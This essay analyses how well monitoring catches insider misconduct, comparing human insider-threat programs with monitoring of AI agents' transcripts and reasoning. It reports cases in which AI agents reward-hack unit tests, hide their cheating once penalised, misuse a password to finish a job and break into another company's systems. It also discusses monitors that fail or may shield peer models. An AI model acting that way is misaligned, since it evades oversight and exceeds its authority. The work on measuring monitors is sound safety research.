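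Every argument for monitoring also depends on the monitor being able to read the record. An agency that buys an agent may hold the logs of the agent's actions while the developer holds its reasoning, and on a classified network the developer may have no right to see either. Korbak and colleagues consider widening access by showing the reasoning to ordinary users, who could then report problems. But they fear that this would put companies under pressure to train models to produce reasoning that looks safe, and they make no recommendation either way.

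## How much misconduct monitoring detects

No agency appears to have published a detection rate for user activity monitoring. The numbers that insider threat programs publish are mostly about their own workload. The Defense Contract Management Agency says that its program has received 292 reports of suspicious behaviour since it began, and that many of them turned out not to describe a credible threat. It is impossible to tell from this count whether the reports covered nearly everything worrying that happened at the agency or only a small part of it.

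People who run insider-threat programs know that effectiveness is hard to measure. INSA's *Measuring the Effectiveness of Insider Threat Programs* (2022) describes an informal survey in which only 32 per cent of respondents said they could determine how effective their program was, and more than half said they were working on it. INSA proposes metrics such as the number of cases opened and the average time to detection, but concedes that metrics can't prove how many incidents a program prevented. Carnegie Mellon University's *Insider Threat Metrics and Measures of Effectiveness* (2017) adds the share of systems with monitoring software and the number of inquiries completed each month. A program could do well on all of these measures and still miss most of the spies in its organization.

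Gaps in coverage limit how much misconduct monitoring can detect. One of the more informative public audits concerns the Internal Revenue Service, which has its own software and analysts looking for insider threats. *Improvements Are Needed for an Effective User Behavior Analytics Capability* (2022), by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, found that 234 of the 351 systems holding taxpayer or personal data were missing from the list of systems the team analysed. If misuse were equally likely on every system, the software could have caught at most a third of it, however good its rules were. Misuse is probably not that evenly distributed, so the actual limit may differ.

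The audit also shows what kind of misconduct the IRS finds. Between March 2020 and December 2021, the team recorded 229 incidents. In 150 of them, employees had opened or tried to open their own tax records or those of relatives or tax preparers. Software can find this fairly easily if it knows who the employee's relatives are. An employee who sells strangers' records is harder to find, because the job requires opening strangers' records. The team sent 109 of the incidents to investigators but recorded the outcome of only three, so it mostly did not know whether its referrals were correct.

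Famous spy cases are also little help in estimating how much monitoring detects. Chelsea Manning confided in an online acquaintance, who told the authorities about her leak to WikiLeaks. The FBI identified Robert Hanssen from a file it bought from a former Russian intelligence officer. In both cases the decisive information came from a person rather than a computer log, but both cases predate the 2011 order, so they can't show what today's monitoring would have caught. Known cases also leave out spies who were never detected.

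### Planted insiders at a real company

An organisation can learn some of what its monitoring software misses by planting misconduct and checking whether the software finds it. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, paid for a trial of this kind. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) reported results from the trial's first two months.

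The data came from about 5,500 people at a company that the researchers are not allowed to name. SureView, a commercial monitoring product that government organisations also use, recorded roughly 1,000 actions per person per day, including logins, emails, instant messages, printing, web browsing and file access. The researchers received the records with the names scrambled.

CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, led a separate red team (people who play the attackers) that invented crimes based on real cases and added the resulting activity to the records of real employees. In the main scenario, three employees conspire over email and instant messages to steal intellectual property and start a rival company. In another, users get around SureView. The red team withheld the answers until the researchers had submitted their results.

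Each detection method ranked user-days from most to least suspicious, where a user-day is everything one person did on one day. Each month had about 150,000 user-days. The red team had planted activity in 98 of them in September 2012 and 44 in October, fewer than one in a thousand each month.

Senator and colleagues' headline figure is an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.979. The AUC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen planted user-day above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But an analyst can only read the top of the list, and counting the planted user-days there suggests weaker detection than the AUC does.

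| User-days an analyst reads, from the top | Planted days found by a general anomaly detector (October, 44 planted, AUC 0.979) | Planted days found by a detector for colluding thieves (September, 98 planted, AUC 0.806) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 9 |
| 100 | 2 | 12 |
| 500 | 5 | 43 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 46 |
| 5,000 | 37 | 48 |

With the general detector, an analyst would find 84 per cent of the planted days after reading 5,000 user-days, or about 240 every working day, but only 11 per cent after reading 500. The detector for colluding thieves has a much worse AUC but puts 43 of its 98 targets in the top 500. The researchers had designed it around a ringleader who recruits colleagues, which happened to be close to what the red team planted. Beyond the top 500 it finds almost nothing more, because it ranks the remaining days no better than chance and skips 33 of them. Which detector is better depends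 on how many people are available to read its output.

These figures somewhat understate how well monitoring works, since an investigator who finds one suspicious day can look up the rest. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, a 2017 follow-up by Goldberg, Young and colleagues, gives the number of user-days an analyst would have to read before reaching the first planted one. With the best detector, it was 17 and 13 for the two groups of conspirators in October 2012. That is impressive, given that the planted events made up only about half a per cent of what each conspirator did that month.

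However, the researchers knew which detector was best only after seeing the answers, and the best one changed from month to month. Goldberg and colleagues therefore tested a way to combine many detectors without knowing the answers. Over 16 months and 54 planted instances of 28 scenarios, the combination came within about five per cent of the best single detector. Its monthly AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.93. In three instances of the same scenario, in which an insider steals data by taking screenshots, it scored 0.81, 0.93 and 0.99.

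The trial's designers acknowledge two limits. First, the results depend on what the red team chose to plant. A detector that watched web browsing did badly in the first two months because the planted thieves made little use of the web, and a different red team could have made it look excellent. Second, the researchers treated all the real employees' activity as innocent. This is reasonable when malicious insiders are so rare, but if one of the 5,500 employees was stealing from the company, the researchers would have counted a correct alert about him as a false alarm. For this reason, Goldberg and colleagues write that they cannot measure the true precision, recall or false-alarm rate, only the rate at which they find what the red team inserted.

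Much academic research on insider detection uses a public dataset, also from CERT, in which software generated the activity of both innocent and guilty employees. Anyone can use it without invading a real person's privacy, but a high score may mean only that a detector has learned how the simulated crimes differ from the simulated ordinary work. Real employees do strange things that nobody thought to simulate, and those cases make detection hard. The DARPA trial, by contrast, used real people's activity as its background data.

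### Agents that cheat on software tests

The best-known early result on AI agents is from Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes their experiment with a reasoning model of the same class as o1 and o3-mini, which are now several generations old. In each task, the agent received a partly written program and had to make it pass all its unit tests, which are short pieces of code that each check whether one part of a program works.

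An agent is supposed to pass the tests by writing the missing code, but it can also rewrite a test so that it checks nothing, or tell the computer to skip the tests. Researchers call these shortcuts reward hacking because the agent gets the reward for a task without achieving the task's purpose.

OpenAI used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, as the monitor and gave it a short set of instructions. One version of the monitor read only the agent's actions, such as its code edits and commands. The other also read the chain of thought. It was far more effective and missed almost nothing that the first version caught. People usually quote the detection rates as 95 per cent with the reasoning and 60 per cent without it, though OpenAI's announcement shows the comparison only as a chart. Reading the chain of thought helped partly because the agent often wrote something like "Let's hack" before doing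 so.

This is good evidence that the reasoning can reveal more than the actions do. It is weaker evidence about how much cheating a monitor finds overall. The chart divides the hacks into those that both versions caught and those that only one of them caught, and it has no category for hacks that both missed. OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every example of cheating in the announcement, but those examples came from the monitor's own flags in the first place. (When OpenAI trained an agent with penalties for incriminating thoughts, it still cheated and almost all of its cheating escaped the monitor, which matters for how models behave under observation.)

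### How researchers score monitorability

Since then researchers have tried to measure monitorability across many kinds of task instead of one kind of cheating. Guan and colleagues published a set of evaluations in 2025 that several later papers have adopted. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) applies six of them to 12 models and sorts them into three types. Intervention evaluations add an outside influence to the prompt, such as a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the influence affected the response. Process evaluations test whether the reasoning reveals the steps needed to solve the task. Outcome-property evaluations test whether the reasoning predicts some property of the final response. In all of them the monitor reads the chain of thought but not the final answer.

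The score has the unattractive name g-mean². According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), it is simply

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity}.$$

The score is sensitivity (the detection rate) multiplied by specificity (one minus the false-positive rate), so a monitor can't score well by flagging almost everything or almost nothing. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of misconduct cases and wrongly flags 10 per cent of innocent ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because its specificity is zero, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

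For intervention evaluations the detection rate is harder to define. Suppose a model answers "B" to a question in 40 runs out of 100. Researchers add a hint that the answer is B, and the model now answers B in 90 runs out of 100. The hint must have caused at least 50 of those 90 answers, but the model would presumably have given many of the others anyway. It would be unfair to expect a monitor to flag all 90. The method in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) therefore divides the share that the monitor flags by the share that the hint must have caused, and caps the result at one:

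$$\text{score} = \min\left(\frac{\text{share of hinted B answers flagged}}{\text{minimum share caused by the hint}},\ 1\right).$$

If the monitor flags 40 of the 90, it scores 40/50 = 0.8. The same paper uses monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions, or every message, to compare how much each kind of access helps. Guan and colleagues' own score for interventions combines the sensitivity with two measures of specificity.

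However, the formula's numerator counts the answers the monitor flagged, whether or not the hint caused them. Nobody knows which 50 of the 90 answers the hint caused, because no single run shows what the model would have answered in that run without the hint. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that researchers compute the score from what they observed, although they want the monitor to detect a counterfactual. In principle, a monitor could flag only the 40 answers that the model would have given anyway and still score 0.8.

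The choice of questions also affects the result. Researchers drop questions on which a hint has no effect, because the monitor would have nothing to find. With few runs, though, some questions will seem to show a large effect by luck, and researchers who use the same runs to choose questions and score them will favour those questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model, avoids this bias by using separate responses for choosing and scoring, with 30 responses for each intervention and 30 without it. The DARPA trial could not repeat a test this many times on the same employee.

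These evaluations test a weaker claim than Korbak and colleagues' claim that the most dangerous acts require so much thinking that the plan has to appear in the text. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tries to get closer to that claim by modifying Guan and colleagues' score to count the reasoning only where the model needs it to reach the answer, and it reports monitoring failures there too. A model that has to write something down to solve a problem may still leave out the key factor that influenced its answer. Long plans probably do leave traces, as the working-memory argument holds, but a monitor may not find the incriminating part in them.

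### Whether reading the reasoning adds anything to reading the answer

A monitor can look good at reading reasoning when it is doing something easier. Three 2026 papers examine this, and their results are less encouraging than OpenAI's. They study mistakes rather than deliberate misconduct, but mistakes are useful here because a wrong argument for a right answer resembles sabotage in that the output looks fine and the problem is in how the model reached it.

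*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) collected 237 solutions to 79 very hard physics questions. Three leading models wrote the solutions in numbered steps, and the researchers planted no errors. Two AI models looked for the first false step in every solution, physicists separately did the same for 174 of them, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the 237 solutions, 130 had a correct answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the correct answer despite an error in the reasoning.

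Eight language models then acted as monitors and labeled each solution as containing an error or not. The table gives their results when they were not given the correct answer. The last column gives g-mean², which is the detection rate multiplied by the specificity.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 73% | 4% | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 18% | 0.63 |
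| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 16% | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 46% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K3 | 39% | 10% | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 62% | 0.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 34% | 26% | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97% | 92% | 0.08 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash has by far the highest detection rate, but only because it flagged almost everything. Two of the other monitors do about as well as chance, while Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do much better. Because results depend so much on which model does the monitoring, any detection rate for chain-of-thought monitoring is incomplete without the name of the monitor.

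Yeadon and colleagues then gave the monitors the correct answer and a warning that a correct answer can still have bad reasoning behind it. The average detection rate rose from 62 to 84 per cent, and the monitors made fewer false accusations. But the gain came from solutions with wrong answers, which a monitor can catch by comparing two numbers. On the 24 solutions with a right answer and a faulty argument, detection fell by about 8 percentage points, although with so few cases this could easily be chance. A rule that only compares answers would have beaten the monitors' average on the whole set, but it would have found none of the 24.

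In one test, the researchers told the monitors that the wrong answer in each of the erroneous solutions was correct. The monitors flagged these solutions at a rate 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had previously found the exact step where the reasoning first went wrong, but it passed the solution in 98 of these after being given the false answer. Better monitors were no safer from this effect. Fable 5 flagged 83 per cent of the erroneous solutions when given no answer and 19 per cent when given the false one.

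The reverse also happened. When the researchers paired sound solutions with an incorrect reference answer, the monitors flagged many more of them, and in 83 per cent of the new flags they cited a nonexistent error partway through the reasoning. This is a bit worrying for anyone who plans to treat a monitor's written explanation as evidence, as a government hub might treat an analyst's notes.

This is limited evidence, because only two of the 24 faulty arguments with right answers contained a failure that mattered to the conclusion. The others involved side remarks, calculations that did not change the answer, or mistakes the model made while exploring, some of which it fixed. A monitor is arguably right to ignore those. However, the experiment with false answers doesn't depend on these 24 cases, and its results moved in the same direction for all seven models.

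Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, found a similar problem in computer security. They asked three open models to analyse code for vulnerabilities, then had a jury of three OpenAI models rate each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the conclusion and the reference answer. For one of the open models, the jury's ratings matched the human labels 42 per cent of the time, while rating every analysis "correct" would have matched 53 per cent. Across all three open models, the jury rated only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Two human experts agreed with each other moderately well, so it was possible to judge the analyses.

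In one case, a model wrote that null characters hidden in a text would make a program reserve too little memory. This can't happen, because a null character marks the end of a text in the program's language, and the functions that measure and copy a text all stop at the same one. The jury unanimously accepted the claim, which sounds like something a security expert would write.

Monitoring appeared to work better in Li and colleagues' other case. They gave models factual questions with a hint attributed to an authority, and a monitor correctly separated the cases where the hint had changed the answer from those where it had not. But a rule based only on the final answer did just as well, so the test gives no evidence that the reasoning helped the monitor. Many reports of successful monitoring could have the same weakness if nobody tested a similar rule for comparison.

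In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained very small models on artificial school arithmetic problems and used a program, rather than a language model, to check every step of their reasoning. On problems like those in training, correct answers almost always came with valid reasoning. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6 per cent of the correct answers had invalid reasoning. More than half of these invalid traces had no errors of form or arithmetic and went wrong only in which quantities they used. In another experiment, models trained on reasoning with some of its words scrambled gave correct answers about as often as before, although none of their reasoning was valid.

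Puduppully and colleagues' models have 124 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a current agent's size, so the result may not carry over. They also say that an invalid trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model. I expect larger models' reasoning to be more reliable on school arithmetic, but it seems likely that their reasoning can also become less trustworthy on unfamiliar problems, even when they aren't trying to hide anything.

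These results are compatible with OpenAI's. The agent in the coding tasks announced that it was going to cheat, so the monitor mostly just had to read what it wrote. To find a flaw in a physics derivation, a monitor has to check the physics. Language models seem to be good at reading, but all except the strongest seem to be poor at this kind of checking. A monitor should therefore do well against an agent that states its intention and much worse against one that slips a bad step into a long and plausible argument. The agent in Rohin Shah's example, which hides flaws in its results, is closer to the second kind.

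### Why nobody has a detection rate from the field

An agency whose monitoring catches 12 leakers cannot calculate its detection rate from that number alone, because it does not know how many leakers it missed. The rate is 80 per cent if three others got away and 12 per cent if 88 did.

This is why research on both insider threats and AI monitoring measures misconduct that somebody planted or already knew about. A red team that works from past cases is also imitating spies who were caught, and those who escaped detection may have behaved differently.

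The share of misconduct that monitoring catches can be estimated roughly, and the methods work better for AI agents than for people. An agency can compare monitoring with a second source. If coworkers' tips lead to 15 leakers and user activity monitoring (UAM) had already flagged 10 of them, that suggests UAM catches about two thirds. But this assumes that leakers who evade UAM are no better than others at hiding from colleagues. Careful leakers probably hide well from both, which would make the estimate too high. The method also requires many known leakers, and most agencies probably have few.

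A developer can instead have people read, from start to finish, a random sample of the runs that its monitor did not flag. If they read 3,000 and find no misconduct, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged runs contains any. If there were a million unflagged runs, up to 1,000 missed cases could still remain. The readers also have to recognise misconduct when they see it. Although physics problems have right answers, the physicists and the AI models in Yeadon and colleagues' study disagreed about whether a solution contained an error in about a fifth of the cases they both examined.

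The evidence doesn't show that agents are easier to catch than people, though supporters of monitoring agents as insiders expect them to be. Nobody has tried the same misconduct on both. The DARPA trial measured stolen files among 150,000 user-days, OpenAI measured cheating on unit tests, and Yeadon and colleagues measured errors in physics. Comparing 84 per cent of planted user-days with Fable 5's 73 per cent of faulty solutions would therefore be meaningless. A fair test could have a red team steal the same customer list twice, once through an employee's account and once through an agent.

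The evidence supports the view that agents are easier to test than human insiders. A developer can plant misconduct in thousands of runs, repeat each one, and vary how much of the record a monitor sees to learn what helps. By comparison, the DARPA red team produced 54 instances in 16 months. It is also fairly clear that reading an agent's reasoning helps when the agent says what it is doing.

But the human trial was a better test in one respect, because its red team included people trying to get around the monitoring software. Goldberg and colleagues' combined detector ranked their activity very high in the first month, with an AUC of 0.98. Nobody had designed the physics errors or the faulty security analyses to get past a monitor. People who would rather limit access first worry mainly about an insider who knows how the monitoring works, and a detection rate for honest mistakes is very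 weak evidence that monitoring would catch one.

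## How many alerts are false and who can review them

Someone has to check the alerts a monitor raises, and its detection rate doesn't show how many of them will be false. An agency could catch every spy on its staff and still spend nearly all its time investigating loyal employees, because even a small false-alarm rate produces many false alarms across a very large staff.

### Why rare misconduct makes most alerts false

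Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, depends on three numbers. Write $b$ for the base rate, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false-positive rate. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}.$$

The numerator is the share of all cases that are both guilty and flagged. The denominator adds the innocent cases that are flagged. If misconduct is rare and most alerts are false, precision is roughly $bd/f$, so halving the number of false accusations about doubles precision. Raising the detection rate from 80 to 90 per cent improves precision much less.

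In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), the computer scientist Axelsson explains this with a medical test that is right 99 per cent of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of having it, because the test flags about 100 healthy people for each sick one. The base-rate fallacy is to ignore how rare the disease is and assume the chance is 99 per cent.

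Axelsson then imagined a small computer network with a couple of dozen users. It produces a million log records a day, which he grouped into 100,000 events, and two of those events are intrusions. A detector that catches both but wrongly flags one innocent event in 1,000 raises about 100 false alarms a day, so only about 2 per cent of its alarms are correct. For two thirds of them to be correct, it can wrongly flag only one innocent event in 100,000. If it did that but caught only 70 per cent of intrusions, 58 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Axelsson doubted that any detector could raise so few false alarms while catching even half of the intrusions.

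He assumed two intrusions a day because he could find few real figures. That rate is too high for insider threats, since a couple of dozen employees will not include two new spies every day.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applied the same reasoning to government staff. The council, which advises the US government on science, was reviewing the use of polygraphs to screen employees at the Department of Energy's laboratories. It considered a hypothetical 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and assumed a polygraph more accurate than the research gave reason to expect. An examiner can set the threshold to catch most of the spies or to avoid flagging most of the loyal employees. The table gives the council's numbers for both settings and the precision calculated from them.

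| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

Overall accuracy is close to useless for judging a monitor when misconduct is rare. With the stricter threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly, but an examiner who passed everyone without testing them would classify 99.9 per cent correctly.

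The council concluded that an agency should treat a failed polygraph only as a reason to investigate, never as grounds for action against an employee. Doctors screening for a very rare disease need either a test much more accurate than the polygraph or a better follow-up test for the people the first test flags. The council knew of no such follow-up test for the polygraph. An insider-threat hub and a developer are somewhat better off because both can check an alert against other records.

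### Two worked examples

Nobody has published the real rates for either kind of monitoring, so the numbers below are invented. They are fairly kind to both systems.

| | Employees on a network | Transcripts of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cases monitored | 100,000 users | 10 million transcripts |
| Real misconduct | 10 malicious insiders | 100 serious cases |
| Detection rate | 80% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 0.1% |
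| True alerts | 8 | 90 |
| False alerts | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |
| Precision | about 0.8% | about 0.9% |
| Missed | 2 | 10 |

The transcript monitor's false positive rate is a tenth of the employee monitor's. But serious misconduct is also ten times rarer among the transcripts, so the two monitors have almost the same precision, and more than 99% of the alerts from each are false.

If a person needs ten minutes to check each flagged transcript, checking all of them takes about 1,680 hours, or 42 40-hour weeks. The number of reviewers a developer needs depends on how long its agents take to produce 10 million transcripts. Eleven full-time reviewers could keep up if the agents took a month, but the developer would need more than 200 if they took a day. The agency has only about 1,000 alerts, but each false one concerns a loyal employee whose personal records the hub may examine.

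For half of the developer's alerts to be correct, the monitor could flag only about 90 of the 10 million innocent transcripts, or one in 110,000. Axelsson reached a similar figure for a very different system. At the 4 per cent false-alert rate of Yeadon and colleagues' best monitor, those 10 million transcripts would produce 400,000 false alerts, though that monitor was checking for physics errors, which is a different task.

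The number of false alerts also depends on whether the false-positive rate is per transcript or, for a monitor that can block actions, per step. Suppose each run has 50 steps and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of innocent steps, independently of one another. The chance that an innocent run has no false alerts is $0.999^{50}$, or about 95 per cent, so the monitor would interrupt almost 490,000 of the 10 million runs. DeepMind's plan reserves real-time blocking for particularly high-risk actions and lets reviewers check low-risk, reversible ones afterwards, which limits how many steps can cause an interruption.

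The few figures OpenAI has released about its own monitoring suggest a much lower alert rate. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, which went to human reviewers, and no real conversation reached the highest level. That is about seven alerts a day, which a small team can easily read. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system.

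However, a developer can always get fewer alerts by raising the threshold, which lets more misconduct go unnoticed. OpenAI's best evidence that this has not happened is that its monitor flagged every interaction its employees had separately reported. But these may be the easiest cases for a monitor to catch, as with leakers whom coworkers report.

### What a second reviewer gains

A second model can reduce the human work by checking everything the first one flags. Suppose, in the transcript example, that the second model confirms 90 per cent of the true alerts and 1 per cent of the false ones. It passes on 81 true alerts and about 100 false ones. Precision rises from 0.9 per cent to 45 per cent, and a person can check these alerts in about 30 hours. However, the second model also rejects nine true alerts, which raises the number of missed cases from 10 to 19 out of 100.

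This calculation assumes that the innocent transcripts flagged by the first monitor are no more likely than other innocent transcripts to be flagged by the second, which is probably wrong. The first monitor has selected the 10,000 most suspicious-looking innocent transcripts out of 10 million, and many of them will look suspicious to any reader. For example, a transcript of an agent attacking a server with the owner's permission looks much like one of an agent attacking without it, if the permission is recorded somewhere else.

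The table shows the results if the second reviewer is certain to confirm some share of the first monitor's false alerts. The reviewer confirms 1 per cent of the rest, as before.

| False alerts that fool both | True alerts left | False alerts left | Precision | Hours of human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | 100 | 45% | 30 |
| 10% | 81 | 1,090 | 7% | 195 |
| 50% | 81 | 5,050 | 1.6% | 855 |
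| All | 81 | 10,000 | 0.8% | 1,680 |

Even a 10 per cent overlap removes most of the gain in precision, though the second reviewer still saves a lot of time. If the overlap is complete, the second reviewer makes things slightly worse, because its only effect is to discard nine true alerts.

A developer who worries more about missed cases could have both models read all 10 million transcripts and send anything either one flags to a person. If the models' mistakes are independent, the pair misses only 1 per cent of the serious cases, but false alerts roughly double to 20,000. If both models miss the same cases, the second finds no additional serious cases.

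Some evidence suggests that language models make the same mistakes. Li and colleagues' jury of models unanimously accepted an impossible security claim, and a false answer misled seven monitors in Yeadon and colleagues' study. Axios reported Dawn Song's worry that a supervisor might protect its peer, which would be a more extreme version of the problem. But monitors can fail together without colluding, since AI systems with similar training could reinforce each other's blind spots, as the Miami Herald points out.

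A second reviewer is probably more useful if it sees different evidence. One that reads the machine's access logs, or checks whether the engineer approved the password, can resolve a case that is ambiguous from the transcript alone. A model from another company may also help, but it can't find a permission that isn't in the transcript.

With employees, an agency can also wait for a second alert. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues for waiting-time policies because acting on every alert is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Suppose the agency in the employee example checks the 1,008 flagged people again over the next month, with the same error rates. If the second result is independent of the first, about six insiders and ten loyal employees set off a second alert, and precision rises to almost 40 per cent. But an employee whose job involves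 copying many files at night will set off the same trigger every month. Waiting also gives the insiders another month to do harm.

### How analysts cope with false alarms

Alert fatigue is the decline in reviewers' attention when most alerts turn out to be false. Most of the evidence comes from security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's computers for attacks. Their work is similar to that of an insider-threat hub, although most of the attackers are outsiders.

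In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, the longer 2000 version of his paper, Axelsson wrote that nobody had run experiments on how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate. He drew instead on research on operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most people lose all faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. In the two worked examples above, more than 99 per cent of the alerts are false.

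For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 security practitioners and then interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres, most of them in Britain. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most detection systems overwhelming. The figure in the title is one lead analyst's estimate, not a measurement. Other practitioners' estimates varied widely. One thought that one alert in 100 was a real threat, and another thought that 50 in 200 were.

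The 99 per cent seems to include two kinds of alert that analysts distinguished in the interviews. They separated false alarms, where nothing relevant to security has happened, from "benign triggers", where the rule has matched what it was written to match but the activity has a legitimate explanation. One centre had a customer that sold a table with the word "drop" in its name. "Drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database, so every sale set off an alarm for an attack. The analysts could not switch the rule off, because a real attacker might use the same words.

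Most of the alarms behind the 99 per cent were benign triggers, according to Alahmadi and colleagues. The tools had correctly detected activity that turned out to be legitimate, but people still had to review the alarms. This may explain why analysts in an earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues complained about the number of alerts but didn't consider false positives a serious problem.

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Reviewing even 24,000 alerts at ten minutes each would take 4,000 hours, and the centre's security team has nine members. Since 2020, software has handled some of the alerts automatically.

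Only 0.01 per cent of the alerts were connected with successful attacks. Another 49 per cent were benign triggers, and at least 27 per cent came from attacks that failed. The network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in the period.

These numbers somewhat exaggerate the reviewing work, because a single case can produce many alerts. In one break-in in November 2021, the attacker used a compromised server to try to log in to other machines, which set off 1,069 alerts of a single type that an analyst can deal with all at once. The centre also runs an unusually open research network, so a closed government network would probably see fewer break-in attempts from outside.

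Analysts can misjudge alerts even when they have time to read them. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at a European security operations centre six cases from the centre's own records. For each case, the analysts had to decide whether the alarm was real and explain why. Of their decisions, 83 per cent were right, but only 39 per cent of their explanations identified the actual cause.

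In one case, the organisation's own server was running a routine scan for weaknesses. The scan looks like an attack, but an analyst who looks up the server's address can dismiss it at once. Analysts complained that some cases lacked information, though they had all the tools they needed to find it. Analysts with more experience or confidence did not give more accurate explanations.

The percentages are rough because they come from 12 people at one centre. They still matter for an insider-threat hub, which has to give reasons when it refers an employee for investigation. An analyst who correctly suspects someone for the wrong reason may send investigators to look in the wrong place.

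None of these three studies measures fatigue. Alahmadi and colleagues recorded what practitioners said about their work, Yang and colleagues counted alerts, and Moosmann and colleagues tested analysts on only six cases. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, lists alerts left undecided as one sign of fatigue. But undecided alerts can also pile up when attentive analysts are too few to review them all. A better test would hide known attacks among the alerts and check whether analysts miss more of them as the share of false alarms rises.

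Alahmadi and colleagues report that most centres avoid automated responses because they don't trust the alarms enough to let software interrupt the business. A high false-positive rate can therefore keep an organisation from using its fastest defence, as well as wasting its analysts' time.

### When an agent oversteps without hostile intent

*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) reports that most of the alerts from DeepMind's million coding tasks had causes other than adversarial intent, often misreading or overeagerness. This does not necessarily mean that most of the alerts were false.

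Whether an alert is false depends on what the monitor is supposed to find. The invoice agent misused a password to finish its job. That alert is false if the monitor is meant to find agents that secretly work against the company, but correct if it is meant to find agents that exceed their authority. A hub that applied the government's definition of an insider threat, which covers carelessness, would have to count the alert as correct.

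The choice can greatly change the measured precision. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 false alerts in the transcript example are cases like the invoice agent. If the developer counts them as misconduct, precision rises from 0.9 to about 21 per cent. The developer would also have to recalculate the detection rate, because the transcripts that the monitor did not flag may contain thousands of similar cases. Using the broad definition of misconduct for precision and the narrow one for detection would make the monitor look better than it is.

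An overeager agent also differs from a benign trigger. The company that sold tables had a legitimate reason for the activity that set off the alarm, and nobody needed to act. But nobody had authorised the invoice agent to use the password, and its company should probably remove the password from the settings file. An agent that attacks a server during an approved security test is closer to a benign trigger. OpenAI's alerts from its own testing are harder to classify, because the monitor correctly identified what happened but there was no real incident.

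Reporting three numbers for each batch of alerts would be clearer: how often the agent did what the monitor described, how often it lacked permission, and how often there was evidence that it was working against its instructions. Reviewers can usually settle the first from the transcript and the second from the company's records. Evidence about intent is much weaker, for the reasons Summerfield and colleagues give.

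### Whether models can do the reviewing

The strongest public objection to relying on agents' reasoning comes from Küsters, a digitalisation expert at the think tank cep, who wrote after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (August 2026), he argued that finding incriminating reasoning in one transcript after an incident is very different from raising a useful alert among millions of transcripts while the agents are running. He based this on a talk by two OpenAI employees. By his account, some of the agents' reasoning appears to have described their actions as illegitimate, so concealment was not the main problem. Yet the monitoring did not detect this, and OpenAI learned of the break-in about two months later from an outage caused by unusually heavy traffic. He wrote that any oversight based on reasoning has to deal with base rates first, and that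 no one had yet done so.

He is right that the public evidence doesn't show otherwise. DeepMind's three main measures of monitoring are the share of activity covered, the share of misaligned behaviour caught and the response time, so they don't include precision, the share of alerts that are correct. OpenAI has reported that its number of alerts is manageable but hasn't published a false-positive rate.

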